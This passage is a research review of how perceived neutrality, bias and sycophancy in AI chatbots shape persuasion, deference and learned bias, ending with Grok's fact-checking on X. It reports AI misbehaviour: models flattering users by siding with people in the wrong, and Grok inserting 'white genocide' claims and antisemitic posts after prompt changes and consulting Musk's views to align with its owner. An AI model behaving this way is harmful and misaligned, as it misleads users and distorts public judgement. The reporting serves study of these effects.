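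This seems to conflict with *Just the Facts*, where warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. However, the estimated loss in that experiment was about 2 points and could have been as large as 6. Its warning also announced an attempt to persuade, while the other revealed a campaign's script and an order to conceal it, so participants may have reacted more to the dishonesty than to the motive. Neither team gave the same warning about a human, so it is unclear whether a person with a hidden script would have lost as much influence as the chatbot.

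## What makes a chatbot look biased or neutral to its users

The notice that halved a campaign chatbot's influence revealed that the chatbot was following a hidden script. Critics of AI usually make the vaguer charge that a model leans towards one political side. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) gives American examples. President Trump has often called AI "woke", and prominent Democrats have pointed out that a model's output may reflect biases in its training data against social groups.

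Goel and colleagues compared people who already considered AI objective with people who didn't, but the two groups may also differ in other ways. DiGiuseppe and Robison instead changed people's beliefs by warning a random selection of them, before they talked to a chatbot, that it was biased.

### A chatbot accused of favouring the other party

In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) for three rounds. Each held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the economists' view without deceiving anyone. Before the discussion, a quarter of the participants saw only a waiting screen, and another quarter read a general notice that AI systems may show bias despite efforts to prevent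 it.

The other half read that ChatGPT was biased against the party they felt closer to. In the light version, Republicans read that such models often train on left-leaning material from the mainstream media and universities, while Democrats read that they often train on right-leaning material from cable news and X. The heavy version added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Trump to Hitler, and saw a photograph of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw a photograph of him with Trump. The facts and photographs were genuine, so choosing among true details could make the same company appear to favor either party.

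Participants rated their agreement with the mistaken belief from 0 to 4 before and after the conversation:

| What participants saw first | Average fall in agreement | Loss of persuasion (95 per cent confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting screen | 1.20 | – |
| Light warning | 0.93 | 23% (9% to 35%) |
| Heavy warning | 0.86 | 28% (16% to 40%) |

Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34.4 per cent gave it up completely after the waiting screen, compared with 22.1 per cent after the heavy warning. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion more than the general notice did, so naming a side mattered. The effect did not differ reliably between Republicans and Democrats, or between people who trusted AI more or less at the start.

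People who had read the heavy warning stayed engaged in the conversation, writing more and arguing more. DiGiuseppe and Robison had another language model compare transcripts in pairs and judge which participant was more argumentative and which was more dismissive. There was little sign that the warning made people more dismissive, although the method measured dismissiveness less reliably. Apparent neutrality may therefore make people less wary, so that they raise fewer objections. But people who read the warning may also have argued more because they remained unconvinced, since someone who has come to agree has little left to dispute.

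The heavy warning also made people less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again (*d* = −0.20) and less supportive of politicians using AI to gather information on policy (*d* = −0.24). It lowered their general trust in AI chatbots by a smaller amount (*d* = −0.10).

### How much neutrality contributes

The researchers assigned the warnings at random, so this result is better evidence that apparent neutrality matters than any correlation between ratings and persuasion. People who read the heavy warning still changed their minds 72 per cent as much as those who saw the waiting screen, so most of the chatbot's influence did not depend on seeming neutral. The 28 per cent difference is not an exact measure of how much neutrality contributes to a chatbot's persuasiveness.

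That figure could be too low. Between 20 and 24 per cent of participants could not correctly recall which bias, if any, they had read about, and some people who saw no warning already thought ChatGPT was biased against their party. All the groups also discussed their mistaken belief, so the experiment did not measure how much their answers would have changed without a conversation. Participants had to agree at least moderately with the belief to qualify, and some would probably have given a lower answer the second time anyway. If this accounted for 0.2 points of the fall in every group, the conversation itself would have moved people 1.0 point without a warning and 0.66 points with the heavy warning, which is 34 per cent less.

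The figure could also be too high, because the warnings did more than make the chatbot seem less neutral. They also presented it as an opponent and gave people a reason to doubt its accuracy, since a model trained on slanted material may get its facts wrong. No group read that ChatGPT favoured their own party. If that message had made the chatbot more persuasive, people would be responding to whether a source is on their side, and a neutral source would be more persuasive than a hostile one but less persuasive than a friendly one. DiGiuseppe and Robison leave this open when they attribute the effect to "perceived neutrality (or perceived partisan alignment)".

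The warning challenged ChatGPT's impartiality but did little to make it seem personal, since it was still a machine. Its remaining influence probably came mostly from its arguments, given that Costello and colleagues' chatbot was much less persuasive without its facts, but some may have come from seeming impersonal.

The study did not present the chatbot as a human economist with the same alleged bias, so it is unclear whether a person would have lost more or less influence. Earlier research on policy information, which DiGiuseppe and Robison use for comparison, is mixed. In some experiments, information persuaded partisans just as well when their own party's leaders took the opposite position. In another, on the Affordable Care Act, its effect fell from 6 percentage points to 3 when the researchers first stirred up party loyalties and then presented the information rudely.

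### Warnings about AI in general

A warning can also discredit AI as a source without naming a political side. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on such warnings, with 1,223 Americans in total. Most participants read a misleading ChatGPT-generated article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. The byline named either ChatGPT or a person called Alex Kennedy. Before reading the article, some of the participants who saw the ChatGPT byline read a warning that AI models can absorb human biases and invent facts.

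In both experiments, the passage lowered people's trust in AI-generated information but did not reliably reduce the article's influence on their economic opinions. ChatGPT's standard disclaimer, that it can make mistakes, had no measurable effect on trust or influence. A correction after the article did reduce the article's influence. When readers received both the warning and the correction, their opinions no longer differed reliably from those of people who had never read the article.

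People can therefore become more suspicious of AI in general and still believe a particular claim from it. Spearing and colleagues suggest that their readers knew too little about economics to find the flaws in the article, even when they were suspicious.

This result may conflict less with the other experiment than it seems to. In the second of Spearing and colleagues' two article experiments, the warning's effect (*d* = 0.25) was about as large as the effect of the heavy partisan warning (*d* = 0.22). But they had only about 100 people in each group, a fifth as many as DiGiuseppe and Robison, and could not rule out chance. In their first experiment, a shorter warning had almost no effect on the article's influence.

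In both experiments, the article had slightly more influence under ChatGPT's name (*d* ≈ 0.2, by a rough calculation), but this difference is again too small to establish with groups of this size.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

Users also judge a chatbot by what it tells them, and chatbots often tell people that they are right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of the posts on average.

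Three experiments with 2,405 people followed. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot had instructions to treat the participant's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other as unjustified and unacceptable. People who talked to the agreeing version rated themselves about a point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more likely to want to use it again.

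Participants often described the agreeing chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", but according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint, they mentioned objectivity about equally often after agreeing and disagreeing replies. In the live conversations, neither version was objective, because the researchers had fixed its verdict before it received any details of the conflict. The experiments had no even-handed version for comparison. The researchers had found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so a chatbot that avoids taking sides may still seem to side with the user.

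Another experiment, with 801 people, used written dilemmas and labelled the same replies as coming from an AI or a person. People rated replies labelled as human higher for quality and trustworthiness, but the label did not measurably change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Replies that agreed with participants had a stronger effect on those who thought the source was objective. Cheng and colleagues conclude that perceived objectivity amplifies the effect of flattery. That is plausible, but accepting a reply could also have made its source seem more objective.

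Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found that people viewed chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and those that disagreed as highly biased. Brief conversations with the agreeing chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, mainly because these chatbots presented facts from only one side. So people could overlook a chatbot's bias even while it was changing their attitudes.

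The two teams' results may differ because they studied different subjects. Tech Policy Press' *What research says about AI sycophancy* notes that the study by Rathje and colleagues dealt with politically polarising topics. A chatbot that disagrees with someone about politics can seem to support the other side, whereas one that criticises how they treated a friend has no obvious side and can seem like an honest adviser.

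People do not always see a chatbot as partisan when it disagrees with them, even about politics. Most people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's waiting-screen group still had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's political bias after it argued against one of their economic beliefs. But the survey question was about left and right, and a person can think a chatbot is biased on one issue without associating it with a party.

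A chatbot that agrees with everyone has an unusual bias in favour of whoever is asking. It might tell a tenant that she should get her whole deposit back, then tell her landlord that he may keep some of it. Each would get a reply that seemed fair, without seeing the other's.

### When a more accurate system seems less biased

Perceived bias also depends on how competent a system seems. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments from 2023 about a false claim that a fall in gun ownership had given Kentucky its lowest rate of violent crime in 50 years. An AI fact-checker replied that gun ownership had not changed. In the larger experiment, 1,072 people then read that the system was either 67 or 97 per cent accurate. Everyone read that a non-partisan group had funded it.

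Participants who saw the higher accuracy figure rated the system about 0.3 points less biased on a seven-point scale, although its verdict and funding were the same. This inference is partly reasonable, because a system that gets only 3 claims in 100 wrong cannot favour one side by much, whereas one that gets 33 wrong could make all its mistakes in the same direction. But an accuracy figure alone does not show whether the mistakes favour one side or are spread evenly.

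General trust in AI was more closely related to perceived bias. For each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale, people rated the system 0.27 points less biased, a difference of about 1.6 points between the lowest and highest levels of trust. Trusting AI may lead people to see it as less biased, or the reverse may be true.

Agreement with the verdict made little difference to ratings of bias. The false claim helped the case for gun control, so the correction was unwelcome to supporters of gun control. Amaddio and colleagues scored participants on a scale from 1 to 7 that combined their views on guns with their general politics. From one end of that scale to the other, ratings of bias rose by only about a quarter of a point on average, which could have been due to chance. The link was stronger among people who distrusted AI. In the smaller experiment, with 302 people and no accuracy figure,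 the overall link was again too weak to detect.

In the larger experiment, supporters of gun control resisted the correction in other ways. They rated the system as less reliable, by about 0.8 points across the same range, and were more likely to keep believing the false claim. Both tendencies were stronger when the system was supposedly 67 per cent accurate, perhaps because that figure made its verdict easier to dismiss.

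These differences in perceived bias are small compared with those in the political conversations. The fact-checker corrected a single statistic and had the backing of a non-partisan group, so people had less reason to suspect it of taking sides than a chatbot that argued with them. The comparison suggests that how much disagreement makes a machine look biased depends on the setting.

### Showing both sides

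Designers can also try to make a chatbot look neutral by giving opposing views equal space. Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, built one called Infobot, which offered eight headlines about climate change in random order. Four led to articles with the mainstream view and four to articles that opposed it, two of which described a secret plot. Users had to choose at least four headlines and read a summary of each article.

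People who believed in conspiracy theories trusted Infobot more than other people did, the opposite of what the researchers expected. In the first study, with 177 Americans, trust averaged 5.48 out of 7 among strong believers and 4.39 among those who mostly rejected conspiracy theories. The two groups had similar views on whether humans cause global warming, so the researchers ran a second study with 58 people chosen for their beliefs about climate conspiracies. The averages were close to those in the first study, at 5.54 for believers and 4.54 for the rest.

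Dubey and colleagues suggest that believers feel the mainstream media neglect their views. A source that gives those views half the space would then seem fairer than what they usually read. Someone who accepts the scientific consensus could see the same four headlines as undue attention to a fringe. If they are right, how balanced a selection looks depends on what the reader expected.

The studies give only limited support to that idea, because they measured trust and not whether Infobot seemed neutral. They also didn't compare Infobot with a one-sided chatbot or a human editor. Participants had read beforehand that news chatbots present "a balanced selection of news items", so they may have trusted the description as much as the headlines. In the first study, the believers were also much younger. About half were between 26 and 40, compared with 17 per cent of the other group, and younger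 people may simply like chatbots more.

People could trust Infobot and still give the two sides unequal attention. In the first study, believers spent less time than the other group on three of the four mainstream articles, though also on one of the alternative ones.

The researchers chose a balanced selection of articles for Infobot, though seven mainstream articles and one alternative would have been closer to scientific opinion. In Dolan's *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust of conspiracy believers* (2026), Dubey warns that equal space can create a false equivalence, and that balance on such a topic "is not a neutral act in itself". Giving each side the same number of articles helps whichever side has the weaker evidence. A chatbot that weighed the evidence instead would look slanted to people who wanted equal space.

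### What a rating of neutrality can mean

Users who call a chatbot neutral may mean only that it agreed with them, that it gave their side a fuller hearing than they expected, or that they think it is good at its job. A chatbot can meet any of these standards and still favour one side.

This makes it less clear whether the neutrality ratings in the experiments by Lu and colleagues and by Ballot and colleagues reflect a cause of persuasion or a result of it. The studies of agreeing chatbots suggest that this could be a serious problem in political arguments, but the fact-checking results suggest it may be a minor one for a short factual correction.

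Researchers can avoid part of the problem by asking people how neutral they think a chatbot is before it gives its answer. They can also have people on both sides rate the same answer, as Amaddio and colleagues did, and treat the gap between the ratings as a rough measure of how much agreement affects them. A more specific question would help too. A researcher could ask the tenant whether the chatbot would have told her landlord the same thing, rather than whether it is biased. She might guess wrong, but her answer would be about impartiality.

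## A biased classifier that people learn from over many trials

Most experiments on advice and persuasion measured what people thought immediately after one number, message or conversation. Someone who uses the same AI system every day may also pick up its biases and apply them without consulting it. For example, a tenant whose chatbot always favoured landlords might come to assume that her landlord is right before she asks it.

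Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied this kind of learning in experiments with a total of 1,401 people. In the main experiment, they varied both where the answers came from and where participants thought they came from, so the effects of content and label can be estimated separately.

### How a 3-point bias became a 15-point bias

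Fifty people looked at 100 sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and judged whether the faces in each set were on average more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sadder and half happier, but participants answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. Most of this small bias came from the early trials.

The researchers then trained a neural network to predict these 5,000 answers. It classified 65 per cent of 300 new sets of faces as "sad". The same kind of network had almost no bias when they trained it on the correct answers.

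The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were unreliable: only 63 per cent were correct. When the faces don't predict how a person will answer, the best guess is the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot tested this by training a network on random answers, 53 per cent of which were "sad". It learned to answer "sad" every time, which matches 53 per cent of such answers. Answering "sad" half the time would match only 50 per cent.

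People did not exaggerate the bias in this way. Another 50 participants saw 100 sets of faces with the first group's answers and then judged ten new sets alone. They answered "sad" 55 per cent of the time, which was not reliably different from the first group's rate.

### Four groups, two sources and two labels

New participants judged 150 sets alone as a baseline, then 300 more with a partner. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the partner's, and could then change theirs. The partner's answers came either from the network or from the people who had learned from the first group.

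Some participants read that the answers came from "an AI algorithm that was trained to perform the task", and others read that they came from "another participant who already performed the task". Each label was true for one group and false for another. In one sentence, Glickman and Sharot misdescribe the group that saw human answers labelled as AI, but their methods section makes the design clear.

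To measure learning, they used only the answers people gave before seeing the partner's answer to the same faces, so copying could not explain a change. When people worked with a correctly labelled AI, their "sad" answers rose from 49.9 per cent at baseline to an average of 56.3 per cent, and reached 61.4 per cent in the last block of 50. The results for all four groups were:

| Source of the answers | Label | Average rise in "sad" answers (points) | "Sad" answers, first and last block | Changed their answer when the partner disagreed |
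|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 | 50.7%, 61.4% | 33% |
| AI | Person | 3.9 | 50.5%, 55.3% | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 | 49.0%, 54.6% | 32% |
| People | Person | 0.9 | No reliable change | 11% |

The correctly labelled AI raised "sad" answers by about 5.5 points more than the correctly labelled people did. Labelling the answers as AI rather than human added 2.5 points when they came from the AI and 1.6 when they came from people, or about 2 on average. Showing the AI's answers rather than human ones added 3.9 points under the AI label and 3.0 under the human label, or about 3.5 on average. By this estimate, the answers account for roughly three-fifths of the difference and the label for two-fifths.

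These shares are imprecise. The reported statistics imply 95 per cent confidence intervals of about 1.2 to 5.7 points for the content effect and just below 0 to 4.3 points for the label effect. The average label effect was not quite statistically reliable, although the label's influence grew reliably from block to block. Glickman and Sharot write that people learned the bias "primarily" because of the AI's answers, but the gap between the two effects could be due to chance.

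The label had a much clearer effect on whether people changed their answer after a disagreement. When they disagreed with the network, they changed their answer about twice as often if they thought it was an AI rather than a person. When they disagreed with human answers, they did so nearly three times as often if they thought the answers came from an AI. In a separate experiment, people with no partner changed only 4 per cent of their answers. An AI label can therefore make people defer far more often on individual cases while having a smaller effect on how they judge the next one.

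"Content" here also refers to the pattern in the network's answers, rather than to facts and arguments like those in a chatbot's message. The network's answers contained about three times as much bias as the human ones and were probably more consistent, which would make the pattern easier to learn. The experiment cannot show how much the greater bias and the consistency each contributed.

### How far to trust groups of 50

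With 50 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect an average label effect only if it was about 3 points or more, and the effect it found was 2 points. The researchers also added the two falsely labelled groups after the others instead of assigning people to all four at random, so the groups may have differed in ways that subtracting each person's baseline does not remove.

As of December 2026, no independent team seems to have published a replication of the four-group comparison. Collins (2025), in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, argues that readers should disbelieve new findings in this field until independent, preregistered replications support them. His complaints include small samples and hidden data, and he estimates that fewer than a tenth of the papers he has read share their data openly. Glickman and Sharot published their data,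 so other researchers can at least check the analysis.

A later experiment with a similar pair of labels did not find more deference to AI. Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, asked 46 people to agree or disagree with advice about whether X-rays showed a broken bone. Each person judged the same 196 X-rays twice, once with advice labelled as an AI's and once with advice labelled as other participants'. They agreed with the advice about equally often under both labels, but took about a tenth of a second longer when it was labelled as an AI's. The researchers interpret the delay as extra caution.

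Several differences between the tasks could explain this. The human advice about X-rays was supposedly the majority view of a group, which people may trust more than one stranger's opinion. People also saw the advice together with the X-ray, while those judging faces had to answer before seeing any advice.

### Objectivity or skill

As in the weight-guessing experiments, apparent neutrality is unlikely to explain the label effect, because a stranger has no obvious reason to prefer "sad" to "happy". The labels also implied different levels of skill, because the AI had been "trained" for the task while the other participant had only done it.

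Glickman and Sharot suggest that participants may have thought the AI was better at the task. In a companion review, *AI-induced hyper-learning in humans* (2024), they give three reasons why people might learn quickly from AI: its answers contain a clearer signal, it can process more data and so produce persuasive arguments, and people think it knows more in some areas. They do not list impartiality. In the face experiment, the AI warranted little extra trust, since it was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the people it had learned from.

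If the AI label works by implying skill, it should lose its advantage when people know that the human is equally accurate. In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with 60 Americans who played an assistant physician. Participants saw a patient's symptom and up to three diagnoses from human or AI clinicians, and knew that each clinician was right 66.7 per cent of the time. They treated human and AI diagnoses as similarly good evidence, but gave the human ones some extra weight. That extra weight disappeared in a second study where the clinicians' accuracy varied.

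One result fits the skill explanation less well. *Students' psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback* compared how language students responded to identical comments on their work when the comments were labelled as coming from a teacher or an AI. The students tended to rate the AI-labelled comments as less accurate, although most differences in ratings could have been due to chance. Yet they made significantly more revisions in response to those comments. People may sometimes act on a machine's advice more readily than a person's without thinking it is better.

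Another possibility is that people expect a machine to follow a consistent rule. A participant might blame a stranger's odd answers on carelessness, but assume that an AI's odd answers reveal a pattern worth learning. In that case, the AI would influence people because it seems impersonal rather than because it seems impartial.

Asking participants how objective the AI seemed would not fully separate these explanations, because a system that seems more accurate can also seem less biased. In the fact-checking research by Amaddio and colleagues, this was especially true of people who trusted AI more. A better test would give the AI and the human partner the same stated accuracy and tell some participants that the human earned a bonus for every "sad" answer. If neutrality matters, the AI label should increase deference most among participants told about the bonus.

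### Moving dots and an accurate AI

Glickman and Sharot's second experiment shows that people can learn both good and bad judgement from an AI. In the experiment, 120 participants watched 100 moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage moved from left to right. They worked with three algorithms in turn, for 30 trials each. One was always correct, one gave estimates that were 25 points too high on average, and one made errors of about the same size in both directions.

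Participants had to decide how much weight to give the algorithm before they saw its estimate, so they could rely only on their impression of its earlier answers. Their own estimates, which they gave first, were 0.6 points too high at baseline and 2.7 points too high when they worked with the biased algorithm. With the accurate algorithm, the average size of their errors fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The algorithm that erred in both directions did not reliably increase participants' bias.

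Longer exposure had larger effects. In two follow-up experiments, each with 50 people who used a single algorithm for five blocks, the biased algorithm increased participants' bias by about 5 points and the accurate one reduced their errors by about 3.6 points. Both effects grew over time.

People judging faces or dots never saw the correct answers, unlike the forecasters who gave up on a model after seeing its mistakes. They could compare the machine's answers only with their own uncertain impressions, which may be why they could mistake a consistent error for knowledge.

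### What people noticed

At the end of the dots experiment, participants rated how much each algorithm had influenced them, from 1 to 7. They rated the accurate algorithm about a point higher than the biased one, but by the researchers' measures the two had influenced them equally. Glickman and Sharot conclude that people were unaware of how strongly the biased algorithm had affected them.

That conclusion depends on comparing an increase in bias with a reduction in error, which are different things. One method divided each change by its starting level, but the average starting bias was close to zero, so a small shift could look very large. The other method measured how far each algorithm stood out from the other two, which is not quite the same as how much it changed people. Participants may also have understood "influence" as the weight they chose to give each algorithm, and overlooked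 the drift in their own estimates.

The evidence therefore suggests that people underestimated a biased algorithm's influence relative to an accurate one's. It does not show that they noticed no influence. It also does not show that they would have noticed more if the source had been a person, because every source in the experiment was labelled as AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) goes further. It describes participants as "systematically unaware" of the AI's contribution, and infers that whole populations could slowly change their cultural outlook without recognising the cause.

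### Portraits of financial managers

The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular system that generates images from written descriptions. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85 per cent of the images showed white men. Men of all races hold about 44 per cent of such jobs in the United States.

One hundred participants repeatedly chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. The six were white, Asian and Black, with one man and one woman from each group. Half of the participants then saw 100 screens of the AI's portraits, for 1.5 seconds each, and the other half saw abstract patterns. White men's share of the choices then rose from 32.4 to 38.2 per cent among those who had seen the portraits, and fell from 28.4 to 27.3 per cent among the others. A follow-up experiment by the same researchers gave similar results.

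Participants knew that an AI had made the portraits, but nobody saw the same portraits labelled as photographs. The result shows that a slanted set of images can change people's judgements, and a magazine that printed mostly white male managers might have the same effect.

Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, found that an AI's recommendations can also push against a stereotype. In four experiments, 782 people chose character traits to match strangers' faces. Recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes strengthened participants' original bias, and those that clashed with the stereotypes reversed it. These experiments also didn't label any recommendations as human. Participants could see the recommendations as they chose, so the changes may not have lasted.

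### After the AI is switched off

Glickman and Sharot left open how long a learned bias lasts. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether people kept a learned bias once the AI was no longer helping them. In their first experiment, 175 students diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in a tissue sample. An AI helped with the first 60 samples and was wrong about every sample in which 40 per cent of the cells were dark. The students then judged 25 samples alone.

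Students who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy misjudged 29 per cent of those samples with its help, and still misjudged 19 per cent after the researchers disconnected it. Working alone, they misjudged only 3 per cent of the samples with 60 per cent dark cells, which were just as hard to call but which the AI had judged correctly. So part of the bias remained, at least for the few minutes that the experiment continued.

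These students estimated that the AI was wrong 22 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 17 per cent. They were aware that it made mistakes, but a person can know roughly how often an AI errs without knowing which of its answers to reject.

Drawing attention to the errors beforehand helped somewhat. Students who had read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong misjudged 13 per cent of the critical samples with its help and 7 per cent without it. Students who had read the equivalent statement that 80 per cent were correct misjudged 20 per cent with its help and 13 per cent without it. The only statistically reliable difference between the groups was in the second half of the assisted phase, when students who had read that 20 per cent were wrong made fewer errors than those given no information.

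In a second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning about AI errors and biases did reduce the bias they acquired. In a third, people who used the AI still made more errors than people who worked without it, even after a warning. The warnings changed how accurate people expected the AI to be, which again suggests that perceived skill matters. But the general warning also mentioned bias, and no group received the same advice from a human colleague with a similar warning about that colleague.

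## Grok as a judge of disputed claims on X

On the social network X, someone who doubts a post can reply "@grok is this true?", and Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posts a public answer underneath. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) found that in early 2026 the answer typically arrived in about a minute. Musk controls both Grok and X.

xAI added Grok to X in March 2025, and "is this true?" was the most common message people sent it over the next six months, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact-checks between February and September 2025. The requests went to Grok or to Perplexity, a rival bot that also answers on X, and made up 7.6 per cent of all interactions with the two. A revised version of the paper, from September 2026, puts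 the number at 1,555,275.

Other teams found that fact-checking made up a larger share. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) put it at 17.8 per cent of 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025, and *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues) put it at 21.7 per cent of a sample from that autumn. The teams covered different months and languages, and they defined fact-checking requests differently.

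People who ask Grok about a claim do not necessarily defer to its answer. Wack and Warren used an AI model to sort users' questions, and it classed about a quarter as rhetorical or not really questions. Some users tag Grok only to mock the person who posted. In the sample of exchanges that Bobek and colleagues studied, 76.8 per cent of users had asked Grok something only once, though the sample would have missed many repeat requests.

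Mei and colleagues describe Grok as a "truth arbiter" when it decides a question that several users dispute, and as an "advocate" when it supplies one user with arguments against another. They also cite research on people who use Grok to correct others while avoiding personal attacks, which suggests that a machine can make a correction less awkward for both the person giving it and the person receiving it. But people may also use Grok because it is quick and convenient, and none of these teams surveyed users about whether they thought it was neutral.

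### Republicans ask Grok, Democrats ask Perplexity

Users who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. Supporters of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Earlier research with professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters found the same pattern.

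Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading a fact-check by one of the bots made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Participants' responses depended on their party when they knew the fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity, so knowing that an AI had done the checking was not enough to divide them.

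### How often Grok agrees with other checkers

In the first version of their paper, Renault and colleagues compared the bots' verdicts on 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the humans 54.5 per cent of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 64.0 per cent of the time. In the revised version, which used 188 posts and three professional fact-checkers, Grok agreed with the professionals almost as often as they agreed with each other (57.9 and 59.3 per cent). Because the professionals disagreed on roughly four in ten posts, these results depend as much on the posts as on Grok.

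The two bots also gave opposite verdicts on 13.6 per cent of the posts that both had rated, with one calling the claim true and the other calling it false.

X has another system for checking claims, called Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes about a post, and X displays a note only if contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Wack and Warren looked at 29,294 posts that people had asked Grok about in January and February 2026 and found that X was displaying a note on only 3.3 per cent of them.

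Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it called 51.4 per cent true. X displayed a note on 7.0 per cent of the posts Grok had called false and 1.6 per cent of those it had called true. A displayed note marks a post as misleading, so these figures imply that Grok and the volunteers agreed on about four in five of the posts with a displayed note. More than a third of the notes on posts Grok had called true disputed the framing or a detail, not the main claim, so they did not really contradict Grok's verdict. Grok was probably not just repeating the notes, since only about 6 per cent of the posts with a displayed note had one showing when someone first asked Grok about them.

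Grok gave people little to check its verdicts against. Only 30.4 per cent of its answers named a source or included a link. Another 59.8 per cent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. Anyone who accepted an unsourced answer without looking further was deferring to Grok.

### Four incidents in 2025

xAI steers Grok partly through a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives along with each question. In 2025 the company had to explain Grok's behaviour at least four times.

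In February, Grok briefly left out sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an unauthorised change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Igor Babuschkin, who worked on Grok at xAI, wrote that an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone to confirm it. He added that the company deliberately left its prompts unprotected so users could see what it was asking Grok to do.

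On 14 May, Grok began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to its answers on other subjects. Musk had promoted the unfounded claim that the country's leaders were pushing for one. xAI said in a statement reported by IT-Online that an unauthorised modification had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that, according to the company, whoever made the change had bypassed its review process. xAI did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

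An AI expert asked Grok who had changed its prompt, and Grok named Musk as the "most likely" culprit, SpaceDaily reported. Grok's answer is not evidence, since a chatbot has no special information about who edits its instructions.

In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) guessed at the time that the cause was a line in Grok's published prompt that encouraged "politically incorrect" claims if Grok could support them. xAI blamed different instructions, including a line describing Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison found that this text had never appeared in the prompts xAI had published since May.

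The same week, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on controversial subjects. xAI said that when asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order to match the company. xAI then added an instruction that answers "must stem from your independent analysis", not from Musk's stated beliefs.

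According to xAI, Grok sided with its owner because it had no opinion of its own, even though people often assume that a machine without opinions is impartial.

### A change between versions in 2026

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, found a later shift in Grok that strange replies had not revealed. He held the same scripted conversations with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. In each, an invented user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked for Grok's position on abortion, and pressed twice more for an answer. Another AI model scored the answers from 0 (most opposed to legal abortion) to 10 (most in favour).

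Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 both often declined to take a position. When Grok 3 did take one, it leaned towards the user's political side. Its answers averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 still leaned towards conservative users, averaging 0.8 for the strongest conservatives, but its answers to liberals averaged between 3.9 and 4.7.

An ordinary bias score would not have shown most of this, because the two versions averaged 5.10 and 4.72 when refusals are counted as 5, the middle of the scale.

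Timoneda reports no explanation from xAI, and he could not tell from outside whether the company intended the change or caused it by accident while training the new model. Some groups in the comparison contain few answers, and the answers come from long scripted conversations instead of short public replies. The comparison shows that Grok's political behaviour changed, but it does not establish whether its verdicts on X also changed.

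### From control of the instructions to influence

Mei and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last week of August 2025. Over the following months, Grok answered about 62 per cent of such posts. At that rate, it would have written about 4.4 million replies that week, or more than 600,000 a day. A single new instruction to Grok could have affected all of them. A newspaper owner who wanted to slant that many answers would need many editors, some of whom might refuse or tell someone.

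Half of the Grok replies that Mei and colleagues checked had 20 views or fewer after two days. Grok's influence therefore comes more from answering millions of people separately than from any single reply reaching a large audience, and few of those people would see enough of the other answers to notice a pattern.

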